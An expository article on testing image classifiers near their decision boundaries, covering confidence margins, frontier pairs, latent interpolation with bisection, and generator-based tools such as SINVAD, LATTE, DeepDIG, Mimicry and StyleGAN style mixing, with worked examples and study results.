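# Testing image classifiers at the decision boundary by latent interpolation and style mixing

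## Classifiers, decision boundaries and generated test images

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. It learns its sorting rule from labelled examples, and nobody writes that rule down. Boundary testing examines the classifier near its decision boundaries, where a slight alteration to an image changes the label. Testers of ordinary software have long looked for faults at such boundaries. Test images near a boundary are hard to produce, because most alterations of an image either just add specks or leave no recognizable picture.

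Since about 2020, software engineers have used generative models, which are networks that produce new images resembling a given collection, to make test images for classifiers. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) searched for test images among the numerical codes that such a model turns into images. In *Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing*, Abdellatif, Riccio and colleagues (2024) exchanged parts of two images' codes using a tool called Mimicry, which appeared in a revised version in 2025.

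### Confidence, label and margin

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values because each pixel needs one each for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic to compute one raw score per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the highest confidence is the label.

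A classifier with three classes, the digits 5, 6 and 9, might give an image scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.35, which sum to 13.22, so the confidences are 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, and the label is 5. The margin is the confidence in the source class, the class from which a search starts, minus the highest confidence in any other class. If 5 is the source class, the margin is 0.56 − 0.34 = 0.22.

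| Image | Confidence in 5 | Confidence in 6 | Confidence in 9 | Label | Margin for source class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | tie of 5 and 6 | 0 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 6 | −0.22 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | tie of 6 and 9 | −0.35 |

Image B lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest confidences are equal. Image D is also on the boundary, but on the part between 6 and 9, and its negative margin means that a search that started from 5 has overshot. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used this margin to guide their search. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, screened their starting images with a similar quantity, the highest confidence minus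 the second highest. This is never negative, so it measures the distance to some boundary but not which side of the source class's boundary the image is on. Exact ties almost never occur in computer arithmetic, as Abdellatif and colleagues point out in the 2025 version, so in practice testers accept near-ties.

A classifier's confidence is an output of the network and does not guarantee that the label is right. Kang and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to build an image that looks like noise to a person but that a classifier labels a cheetah with high confidence.

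Experiments on boundary images draw mostly on five public collections:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, of which 10,000 are for testing.
- FashionMNIST has the same format and the same numbers, but shows articles from the clothing retailer Zalando in ten categories.
- SVHN contains about 99,000 colour images of house-number digits cut out of Google Street View, often with neighbouring digits and clutter in the frame.
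- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of everyday objects in ten classes, at only 32 by 32 pixels.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, which researchers usually use in a version with 1,000 classes; the 2025 Mimicry experiments kept the first ten of these, seven kinds of fish and three of birds, at 128 by 128 pixels.

### Boundaries in ordinary software

Boundary value analysis tests the ends of input ranges because programmers often set a limit one step off. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, use the example of a registration form that should accept logins of 6 to 15 characters. The tester divides the possible lengths into partitions, ranges within which the program should behave in one way: 0 to 5 is too short, 6 to 15 is valid, and 16 or more is too long. The tests then use the lengths at the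 ends of these ranges, which are 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. If the programmer wrote "reject if length < 5" instead of "reject if length < 6", the form would wrongly accept a login of five characters. The test at 5 would expose this mistake, but tests at 3 or 10 would miss it.

The choice of neighbouring values also matters. Hamburg and Roman list ten conditions for the lower limit, each with a wrong comparison operator. Tests at 5 and 6 catch eight of them. They miss "reject if length = 5", which handles both values correctly but wrongly accepts every length below 5. A test at 4, or at any shorter length, catches this error.

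Boundary value testing depends on a specification that says where the limit should be, and on an order in which 5 comes next to 6. Even for ordinary software, the specification is often unclear. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) states that no clear and objective method exists for identifying partitions or the boundaries between them. In *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) distinguish the expected boundary, which follows from the specification, from the actual boundary in the running program, and define boundary value testing as checking whether the two coincide. The two boundaries differed in the date library of the programming language Julia, which accepted the day after its own stated maximum date.

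For images, no document specifies which arrangements of 784 brightness values make a 5 and which make a 6; people simply recognise the digit. Images also have no natural order along a line. Hamburg and Roman say that their technique does not readily apply when behaviour depends on several variables together. Five test values for each of two inputs make 25 combinations, but five for each of 784 pixels make a number of combinations that is 548 digits long. Nearly all of those images would be noise.

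Training fixes a classifier's actual boundary, but there is no written boundary to check it against. This reverses the usual order of testing. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021), the tester first explores the data to find where the classifier draws its boundaries. The judgement of whether a boundary is in a sensible place comes afterwards.

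### Frontier pairs and boundary inputs

The idea of defining a boundary by pairs of inputs does carry over from ordinary software to neural networks. For ordinary software, Dobslaw and colleagues adopt Hierons's definition, in which a boundary consists of pairs of inputs that are close together but belong to neighbouring partitions, such as logins of 5 and 6 characters. Riccio and Tonella, who introduced the term "frontier of behaviours" with their tool DeepJanus, use pairs for neural networks. A frontier pair is two similar inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary, one that the classifier labels as expected and one that it does not.

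A boundary input, by contrast, is a single image at or very near the decision boundary, on either side. Frontier pairs and boundary inputs can each occur without the other. Suppose a three-class classifier returns confidences of 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07 for one drawing of a 5, and 0.15, 0.78 and 0.07 for a similar drawing of a 5. The two drawings form a frontier pair because a small change has flipped the label from 5 to 6. Neither is a boundary input, since their margins, 0.69 and −0.63, are both far from zero. A third drawing of a 5, with confidences of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, is a boundary input because its margin is only 0.02. The classifier still labels it correctly, so it is not a failure, and there is no label change to form a frontier pair.

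A network's confidences normally vary continuously, so if one drawing of a frontier pair changes gradually into the other, the margin must pass through zero along the way. The boundary therefore lies between the two drawings, but the pair doesn't give its exact position. To record a frontier pair, a tester needs the correct label, a measure of how similar two images are, and a similarity threshold, which someone has to choose. Recording a boundary input requires the confidences, which are unavailable if the classifier returns only a label.

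### Images that mean something

Ordinary programs often reject malformed input, but Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) observe in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that a neural network classifies anything of the right size, including static. Testers therefore need a notion of the validity domain, the inputs that the system is meant to handle. Riccio and Tonella judge a system's quality by the overlap between this domain and the region where the system goes wrong. A digit classifier that fails on a 5 anyone can read has a defect, but they count it in the classifier's favour if it fails only once the 5 has become unreadable or has turned into a 6.

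For some systems, part of the validity domain is written down. In the same study, Riccio and Tonella tested a self-driving car in simulation and could check the generated roads against American highway guidelines, which set a minimum radius for curves. No such guideline exists for handwriting, so they asked people which digit each image showed.

The validity domain is a tiny part of what a classifier can receive. With 256 grey levels for each of 784 pixels, the number of possible pictures has 1,889 digits, and MNIST contains 70,000 of them. Random pixel values almost never produce a picture that people can read. Small changes to the pixels of a real image keep it inside the validity domain, but they only produce a slightly disturbed version of the same image.

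Kang and colleagues ran a guided search for test images on a digit classifier, once over pixels and once over the codes of a generative model. Each search began with random values, added a random amount to one value at a time, and kept each change that brought the image's "surprise" nearer to a chosen level. Surprise measures how far the network's internal activity departs from its activity on the training images. Both searches reached a similar score, but the pixel search produced static, while the other produced something that looks like a digit. They print only one pair of images, judged by eye, so the comparison illustrates the difficulty of searching over pixels more than it measures it. However, when they plotted the network's internal activity, the pixel-made images lay at the outskirts of the training digits and the others lay closer in.

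### Two kinds of generative model

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Both are trained to make the rebuilt image match the original. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this is not enough to produce new images, because the space of codes has no structure and a code picked at random usually decodes to something meaningless.

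The variational autoencoder fixes this by having the encoder return a distribution of possible codes for each image instead of a single point. Training adds a penalty when that distribution strays too far from a standard bell-shaped distribution around zero. The penalty makes the distributions for different images overlap, so the decoder has to learn to make sensible images across the whole region. But the penalty also conflicts with accurate reconstruction. According to *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), if the encoder returned the same standard distribution for every image, the code could carry little information for rebuilding the image.

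For MNIST, Kang and colleagues used codes of 400 numbers, a modest reduction from the 784 pixels in each image. The codes are useful because the decoder tends to turn a changed code into another digit, whereas almost any change to the pixels themselves spoils the digit.

A generative adversarial network, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), achieves a similar result by training two networks against each other. The generator turns a random latent code into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates how likely each is to be real. It learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess,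 after which a tester needs only the generator.

The search starts from a seed image. With an autoencoder, the seed can be a real image from the test set, with a known label. The basic adversarial design has no encoder, so the tester generates the seed from a random code, and the resulting image has no label. Mimicry therefore uses a class-conditional generator, which takes the wanted class as a second input, and discards any seed that the classifier under test does not assign to that class. Its generator is a StyleGAN, a variant of the adversarial design that gives separate control over coarse and fine features.

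Both kinds of model learn only an approximation of the validity domain from a finite set of images, and Kang and colleagues warn that this approximation may be poor. A decoded image is a good candidate for a valid test, but a person still has to check that it is valid.

### Directions of search, and adversarial attacks

An untargeted boundary search accepts any change of label, while a targeted search moves from the source class towards one chosen class, the target. In an example from Abdellatif and colleagues, a ten-digit classifier gives an image 0.4 for the digit 5, 0.2 for the digit 6, and 0.1 or below for every other digit, so the search targets 6. Merabishvili and colleagues consider targeted search usually more efficient because it stays between two classes instead of spreading over thousands of dimensions, but they take this from earlier work and did not measure it. Choosing the target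 also tells the tester which part of the boundary is being tested. Without a target, the search tends to end wherever the label changes most easily.

Adversarial attacks look similar because they also make a classifier change its label, with or without aiming at a particular class. The usual attack adds a small, carefully computed disturbance to the pixels of an existing image. Because the disturbance is so small, a person still sees the same picture, so the correct label has not changed and the new label is an error. A step in latent space, however, can change the correct label. It may bend the stroke of a 5 until the figure really is a 6, in which case the new label is correct.

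Testers accept this loss because they can find varied failures on new, realistic inputs. Kang and colleagues doubt that errors found by changing pixels within some region of an image matter much, since such changes are unlikely in practice and it is unclear how to fix the errors. A digit with an oddly closed loop, however, may well appear on a real envelope. Duan and colleagues add that an attack is meant to succeed within a stated limit on the disturbance, whereas a test should uncover many different failures. Merabishvili and colleagues class boundary testing as generalisation testing, which looks for new and valid inputs, rather than robustness testing, which disturbs an input while keeping its meaning.

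## Moving between two latent codes until the label changes

A tester can make a boundary image from two images that the classifier puts in different classes. Mixing their latent codes in gradually changing proportions produces a series of images running from one to the other. The label must change somewhere along the series, and repeated halving quickly finds a place where it changes.

### The basic procedure

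With an autoencoder, the tester encodes a real image of the source class into a code z₀ and a real image of the target class into a code z₁. With a basic adversarial generator, the tester draws random codes until the classifier has assigned one of the resulting images to each class. Latent interpolation then gives a mixed code for every t between 0 and 1:

z(t) = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

At t = 0.25, for example, every number in the code lies a quarter of the way from its source value to its target value. The decoder turns z(t) into an image, and the classifier labels that image.

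The tester should first check the decoded versions of the two original images, because autoencoders rebuild images imperfectly. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), the journal version of the SINVAD study, shows an oddly drawn 7 that turned into a 3, a 4 or a 9 when the code had only one or two numbers. Kang, Feldt and Yoo also tested a ten-class classifier on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It labelled 67.4% of the original test images correctly, but only 59.5% after a very deep variational autoencoder had rebuilt them and 32.6% after a simple one had. If the rebuilt source image already has the wrong label, the search starts on the wrong side of the boundary.

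Bisection tests the midpoint of the interval in which the label changes and keeps the half whose ends still have different labels. Here is an invented example with the three-class classifier for 5, 6 and 9, moving from a 5 to a 6:

| Query | t | Confidence in 5 | Confidence in 6 | Confidence in 9 | Label | The label changes between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 | |
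| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 6 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.4375 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 7 | 0.40625 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.40625 and 0.4375 |

After k halvings, the interval is 1/2ᵏ wide. Ten halvings narrow it to 1/1024, or about 0.001, and twenty narrow it to about a millionth. Ten halvings take twelve queries, including the two ends, while testing evenly spaced values of t would take about a thousand for the same precision.

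A narrow interval in t does not guarantee a small margin. In the last interval of the table, the margin falls from 0.09 to −0.13 while t grows by about 0.03, a slope of about 7. If that slope holds, an interval of 0.001 leaves the margin within about 0.007 of zero, but a classifier whose confidences change faster would need more halvings to get that close. Bisection needs only the labels to choose which half to keep, but a tester who can also see the confidences can stop once the margin is small enough.

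The two ends of the final interval are nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently. If people still see the source class in both, the images form a frontier pair, and the classifier has mislabeled one of them. But the correct label also changes somewhere between a 5 and a 6, and only people can judge whether it changes before or after the classifier's label does.

### Mixing codes and mixing pixels

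The same halving works on pixels, without a generative model. In their 2020 study, Kang and colleagues compared mixing pixels with mixing latent codes on images of digits. To mix pixels, they replaced the codes in the formula with the brightness values of the two images. The halfway picture then shows both digits faintly, one on top of the other. When they mixed the codes and decoded the result, the intermediate pictures all looked roughly like digits.

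They also plotted the classifier's internal activity along both paths, reduced to two dimensions. The pixel path ran straight from one end to the other, regardless of how many training images lay nearby. The latent path passed quickly through regions with few training images and more slowly through regions with many. This fits what they saw in the pictures, but they judged only a few examples, and by eye.

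Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) showed in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that plain pixel mixing can work badly. They paired random training images from two classes and repeatedly bisected the line between them until the classifier's confidences in the two classes differed by less than 0.0001. The resulting clothing pictures contained both a pair of trousers and a pullover.

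Their own method, DeepDIG, also bisects over pixels, but it first brings the two ends close together:

1. An autoencoder learns to redraw images of the source class so that they stay close to the originals but receive the target label. Its training minimises the squared difference from the original plus 0.8 times a penalty, which shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the target class grows.
2. A second autoencoder learns to redraw those results so that they stay close to the first redrawing but receive the source label again.
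3. Bisection runs along the straight pixel line between the two redrawn images.

Both ends now resemble the same original, so a mixture of them no longer looks like a double exposure. The method uses the autoencoders to redraw images and never interpolates between their codes. Training them requires the classifier's gradients, which describe how changes to the image affect its output, and the tester has to repeat the training for every ordered pair of classes. Karimi and colleagues checked the pictures by eye and found that the CIFAR-10 images had lost their colours but were still visibly cars and birds.

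They also counted how often bisection succeeded. As another baseline, they paired each image with the nearest image across the boundary, measuring distance in the network's internal features.

| Classes | Classifier | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 2 | Convolutional | 98.66% | 79.33% | 86.48% |
| MNIST, 1 and 2 | Fully connected | 99.19% | 48.48% | 22.50% |
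| CIFAR-10, car and bird | ResNet | 70.60% | 12.06% | 13.62% |
| CIFAR-10, car and bird | GoogLeNet | 73.65% | 13.96% | 38.47% |

### Third classes and repeated crossings

The bisection algorithm that Karimi and colleagues used fails only when the classifier assigns a midpoint to neither of the two classes, so their success rates also measure how often a third class appears. With the ResNet classifier, this happened in about 88% of cases on the straight pixel line between a random car and a random bird. Latent paths may well do better, because pixel mixtures of photographs look strange, but Karimi and colleagues did not test any.

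When a midpoint gets a third label, the tester can continue the search instead of giving up. Suppose the classifier labels a path from 5 to 6 as 5 up to t = 0.3, then 9 up to 0.6, and 6 after that. It labels the first midpoint, t = 0.5, as 9. A tester who accepts any change of label can treat every label other than 5 as the far side, and bisection will then converge on 0.3. This is a real boundary of the source class, but with 9 instead of the intended 6. If the tester instead treats every label other than 6 as the near side, bisection converges on 0.6, the boundary between 9 and 6.

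A path can also cross the same boundary several times. Suppose the label is 5 up to t = 0.2, 6 up to 0.3, 5 again up to 0.6, and 6 after that. The first midpoint, at 0.5, is labeled 5, so bisection discards the first half of the path and ends up at 0.6. It misses the change at 0.2, which is probably more interesting to a tester because the image there is closer to the original 5. Testing 20 evenly spaced points first would reveal all three changes, but it takes 20 more queries and could still miss an interval narrower than 0.05.

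Karimi and colleagues used such repeated changes to measure how winding a boundary is. They drew a straight line between two boundary images, classified points along it, and divided the number of label changes between neighbouring points by the number of points. For example, three label changes across ten points give 0.3. The average over many pairs of boundary images is high if the boundary winds back and forth across these lines, and low if it is smooth.

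Even if a path crosses the boundary only once, that crossing need not be the boundary's nearest point to the seed, because the target image fixes the path's direction. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the seed, a path at 60 degrees to the shortest route reaches it at a distance of 2, and one at 80 degrees reaches it at 5.8. A crossing at t = 0.42 therefore measures how far the seed is from the boundary in only one direction, and the classifier may be much more fragile in another. Bisecting towards many target images and keeping the shortest distance helps, but it takes ten or more queries per image.

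### Why the middle of a straight line is unusual

Straight lines between random codes also pass through codes that hardly ever occur in a generator's training. The numbers in a random code are usually independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the length of a code with d numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares) is close to √d. For example, codes of 400 numbers nearly always have a length between 18 and 22.

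Halfway between two such codes, every number is the average of two independent draws, so its variance is ½ instead of 1. The length of the mixed code is therefore only about √200, or 14.1, which is some eight standard deviations below the usual length of 20. Random draws practically never land that close to the centre, because a 400-dimensional space has so little room there, even though a normal distribution is densest at zero. The generator's training therefore gives little assurance about the images it makes from such codes.

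The usual remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₁

Here θ is the angle between the two codes. Two random codes of 400 numbers are almost at right angles, so at t = 0.5 each gets a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the mixed code keeps a length of about 20. Bisection works as before because t still runs from 0 to 1. The arc corrects only the length of the code, so it can still pass through a third class or cross a boundary several times.

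The calculation applies to codes drawn at random. An encoder's codes for real images may not have the typical length, so the argument for an arc is weaker for those codes. Kang and colleagues mixed encoded digits along straight lines and still got plausible pictures.

### SINVAD's search around the seed

To find its test images, SINVAD does without a path between two images. Kang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate codes, selects the best, and recombines and alters them to form the next generation. Each candidate image i receives a score, which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

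- f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i the same label as the seed i₀
- f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

E is the encoder, so the second line is the distance between the codes of the candidate and the seed. If the seed is a 5, a candidate that the classifier still calls a 5 scores infinity, however close it is. A candidate classified as a 6 at distance 6.0 scores 6.0, and one classified as a 9 at distance 4.5 scores 4.5, which is better. The search is therefore untargeted. A variant gives infinity to every label except a chosen target, and Kang and colleagues used it to find out which digits a classifier confuses.

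The algorithm starts with a random test image and adds standard normal noise to its code to create the first population. It decodes and scores each candidate, then keeps those with the lowest scores. To make a new candidate, it cuts two parent codes at the same random place, joins the first part of one to the second part of the other, and adds a little noise. The 2024 version also resets some of the changed numbers to the seed's values. Kang and colleagues found that this speeds up the search considerably.

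Minimizing the score leads to the boundary even though the score does not include the margin. If the best candidate lay well beyond the boundary, the tester could lower its score by moving its code slightly towards the seed without bringing back the old label. The lowest possible score therefore belongs to an image just past the boundary. A real search stops earlier, at a candidate close to the boundary.

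The infinite score is the same for a candidate that almost changes the label and one that is nowhere near doing so, so the search can only make progress once some candidate has crossed the boundary. This is probably why the large initial noise helps. Standard normal noise across 400 numbers has a length of about 20, the same as a random code, so many of the first candidates should land far from the seed, and later generations can move back toward it.

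Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searched outwards from the seed instead. Their score is the margin, so it falls steadily as a candidate approaches the boundary. The search begins with small changes to the seed's code, doubles their size whenever the best score stays the same, and stops at the first negative margin. The resulting image is misclassified, but a large last step can put it well past the boundary. A tester who wants a boundary input could then bisect between that image and the seed.

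### How close SINVAD's images come to the boundary

In the 2020 study, Kang and colleagues tested closeness to the boundary indirectly, using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units and is normally used only during training. They left it on while classifying, so the same image could receive different confidences from one run to the next. These small changes to the network should strongly affect the confidence for an image near the boundary.

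Their measure of variability is the sum of the standard deviations of each class's confidence. Suppose three runs give an image confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the digit 5, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the digit 6. Each standard deviation is 0.3, so the variability is 0.6. If the confidence in 5 instead stays between 0.97 and 0.99, and the rest goes to 6, the variability is about 0.02.

The average variability was 0.7456 for 10,000 generated images, compared with 0.1365 for ordinary MNIST test images. The same table lists 0.7853 compared with 0.0202 for CIFAR-10, but the study otherwise describes experiments only on MNIST and SVHN, so it is unclear which classifier and images the CIFAR-10 figures refer to.

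The large difference on MNIST could come from closeness to the boundary, but it could also come from the decoder. Only the generated images had passed through it, and a network may be unstable on images unlike its training data. A comparison with decoded images from the middle of a class would have separated the two effects.

The journal version replaced dropout with a direct measurement, the highest confidence minus the second highest:

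| Dataset | SINVAD images | Test images | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0638 | 0.9957 | −0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1330 | 0.9186 | −0.92 |
| ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels | 0.0423 | 0.1953 | −0.56 |

Cliff's delta compares every generated image with every test image. It is −1 if the generated image always has the smaller gap and 0 if neither group tends to have the smaller one. The effect is weakest on ImageNet, where the classifier had 1,000 classes and was already unsure about ordinary test images. The ImageNet figure also comes from only 200 generated images, compared with 10,000 for each of the other two datasets.

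These results show that the generated images lie much closer to a boundary than test images do, which the dropout test had left uncertain. The generated images are still not ties, because an average gap of 0.06 or 0.13 is hundreds of times larger than the 0.0001 at which Karimi and colleagues stopped their bisection.

### LATTE's single step towards many images

LATTE, the tool that Duan and colleagues presented in 2026, neither bisects nor searches. It takes one step of fixed size from the seed towards an image of another class, and then does the same with another image. The autoencoder is a VQ-VAE, which has a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training. Before decoding, it replaces each vector in an image's code with the nearest entry in the codebook. This replacement is called quantisation. LATTE makes a test image as follows:

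1. Encode the seed.
2. Pick one of the other classes at random, pick a random image from it, and encode that image too. Its code is the anchor.
3. Divide the straight line from the seed's code to the anchor into ten equal segments and move along a fixed number of them, three by default.
4. Quantise the resulting code.
5. Decode it and give the image to the classifier.

LATTE counts a failure if the label differs from the seed's original label. Before quantisation, the new code is 70% seed and 30% anchor, which is the same arithmetic as latent interpolation with t fixed at 0.3. Duan and colleagues stress, however, that the anchor only supplies a direction and that the method does not recombine two parents.

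A fixed step can stop short of the boundary. In the invented example above, the label changed just above t = 0.4, so a step to 0.3 would have produced another 5 and no failure. With a different anchor, the same step might go far beyond the boundary. But the tester can try more directions, because LATTE could try twelve with the twelve queries needed to locate one crossing to within 0.001. The choice of the next image also doesn't depend on the classifier's answers, so the computer can decode and classify many images at once.

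Quantisation ensures that the decoder only receives vectors from the codebook, as it did in training, but it also makes the image change in jumps along the path. Suppose one vector of the code lies at 0 for the seed and at 4 for the anchor, and the codebook has entries at 0, 1.5 and 4. A step of 10% moves the vector to 0.4, which quantisation returns to 0. A step of 30% moves it to 1.2, which becomes 1.5. A tester who bisected along a LATTE path would therefore find the jump at which the label changes, but not necessarily an image for which the classifier is equally confident in two labels.

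Duan and colleagues tested step sizes from one to five segments on six classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They left out longer steps because the images resembled the anchor more than the seed. For each step size, they counted failures and measured "semantic drift", the distance between the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, extracts from the seed and the test image. A drift of 0 means the two sets of features point in the same direction.

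Failures rose with the step size but began to level off at three or four segments, while drift kept growing. Drift was 0.112 on MNIST and 0.066 on ImageNet at three segments; at five, it reached about 0.29 for one MNIST classifier and just under 0.18 for one ImageNet classifier. Duan and colleagues chose three segments as the best compromise.

The direction of this trade-off is plausible and was the same for all six classifiers, but the exact counts are less certain. For the MNIST classifier LeNet-5 at three segments, the paper reports more than 4,300 failures in its discussion of step size but 2,875 in its main results, for what should be the same setting. It also describes the budget both as 10,000 images per seed and as 10,000 in total, so the counts can't be converted into reliable failure rates. A changed label counts as a failure whether or not people still see the seed's class, so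 some of the extra failures at longer steps may be images that no longer show that class.

Duan and colleagues also compared an ordinary variational autoencoder with VQ-VAEs that had 128, 256 or 512 codebook entries. All three VQ-VAEs produced images statistically closer to the real ones, and the team chose 512 entries. This experiment measured only image quality, so it does not show whether quantisation also helps to find failures.

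### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which make more realistic photographs than older generators, learn to remove noise from images. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps, often guided by a class or a text description. The initial noise can serve as the latent code, so a tester can alter or mix it like any other code. However, each image takes a lot of computation because it requires many passes through a large network.

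Maryam and colleagues ran their outward search on all three kinds of generator, with 100 seeds each. For diffusion they used Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, and adapted it to each dataset. Two people judged each image that had changed the classifier's label, and an image counted only if both agreed. These are the results with the larger of two initial step sizes:

| Dataset | Generator | Milliseconds per image | Images with a changed label | Valid | Valid and still the seed's class |
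|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Variational autoencoder | 0.27 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.7 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 961 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational autoencoder | 2.5 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 1.7 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 1,903 | 87 | 54 | 37 |

On MNIST, the diffusion model was the slowest generator and the worst. Maryam and colleagues suspect that a model first trained on colour images adapts poorly to grey digits. But on CIFAR-10, it produced seven times as many useful failures as the adversarial generator. At these speeds, generating the twelve images of a ten-step bisection on CIFAR-10 would take about 23 seconds with diffusion and 0.02 seconds with the adversarial generator. Running the genetic search with diffusion for all 250 generations of 25 images would take more than three hours per seed, although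 on CIFAR-10 it needed only 14 generations on average.

In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the boundary to generate images with a diffusion model, but for training detectors that flag images belonging to none of the known classes, not for testing a classifier. They trained an encoder whose features match the class descriptions that Stable Diffusion takes as input, and classified each image by the description closest to its features. They then moved the features in small steps in the direction that most reduces the fit with the correct class, and counted the steps until the label changed. They treated the features that needed the fewest steps as closest to the boundary, moved these across it and a few steps further, and used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the result.

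Following the gradient approximates the shortest route to the boundary better than a straight line to some other image does. But the boundary belongs to the classifier built on these features, so a tester would still have to check whether another classifier changes its label at the same place. Liao and colleagues also treat images beyond the boundary as belonging to no class, although these images could just as well be good examples of the neighbouring class. The method did work for their purpose of detecting foreign images. With the detector set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images, it wrongly accepted 10.67% of the foreign ones, compared with 40.31% for the best earlier method. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the improvement was much smaller, from 38.76% to 35.37%.

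*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to combine two classes without mixing two codes. At every denoising step, one classifier signal pulls the image towards a base class and another pulls it towards a target class. The balance between the two signals plays the role of t, but it acts throughout denoising instead of fixing a starting code.

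Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) test classifiers in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, but they look for targeted misclassifications rather than ties. Their tool, HyNeA, attaches an auxiliary network to a frozen diffusion model and trains it afresh for every test image. The training objective is to raise the classifier's confidence in the target class while keeping the pixels close to those of the first image, and training stops as soon as the label changes. This needs the gradients of the classifier and of the whole denoising process, but very few attempts. On ImageNet, HyNeA averaged 17 to 25 classifier queries per test image, depending on the classifier, and took 64 to 98 seconds.

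In the same comparison, Mimicry needed about 2,500 queries but took only slightly longer, because its StyleGAN generator is much faster. Weissl and colleagues estimate that the same number of queries with a diffusion model would take about 1,150 seconds (19 minutes) for each test image.

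## Swapping generator layers between two classes

Latent interpolation generates the whole image from one mixed code, so as a 5 turns into a 6, its slant, stroke width and loop all change together. StyleGAN is a generator that feeds its code into each layer separately, so a tester can give most layers the code of a 5 and the remaining one or two the code of a 6. Mimicry 2024 uses StyleGAN to search for frontier pairs in this way.

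### How StyleGAN builds an image

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) divides the generator into two networks. The mapping network has eight layers and turns the random code z into an intermediate code w. Both codes have 512 numbers. The synthesis network turns w into an image. It always starts from the same learned block of numbers, a grid of 4 by 4 positions, so images differ only because of w and added noise.

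The synthesis network enlarges this grid step by step, doubling its width and height each time, and has two layers for each size. A face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 18 layers, and an image of 32 by 32 pixels takes eight, which is the number that Mimicry 2024 works with. Each layer does the following:

1. It computes a set of feature maps, grids that record how strongly some visual pattern occurs at each position.
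2. It adds random noise, which supplies incidental detail such as the placement of single hairs.
3. It rescales each feature map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. It computes two numbers per feature map from w, multiplies the map by the first and adds the second. All these numbers together are the layer's style.

For a feature map x with average μ and standard deviation σ, steps 3 and 4 give:

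new x = scale × (x − μ) / σ + shift

Suppose a map has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and its value at one position is 5. Rescaling turns the 5 into 1. A style with a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.2 then makes it 0.7, while another image's style, with a scale of 2 and no shift, makes it 2. The same pattern will have a much stronger effect on the second image.

Step 3 removes the average and spread set by the previous style. Each style therefore controls only one layer's computation before the next style replaces it, so swapping a single style changes some aspects of an image and leaves others unchanged. StyleGAN2, the successor, applies the styles to the layer's weights instead of its feature maps (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020, *StyleSpace Analysis*), but every layer still has its own style.

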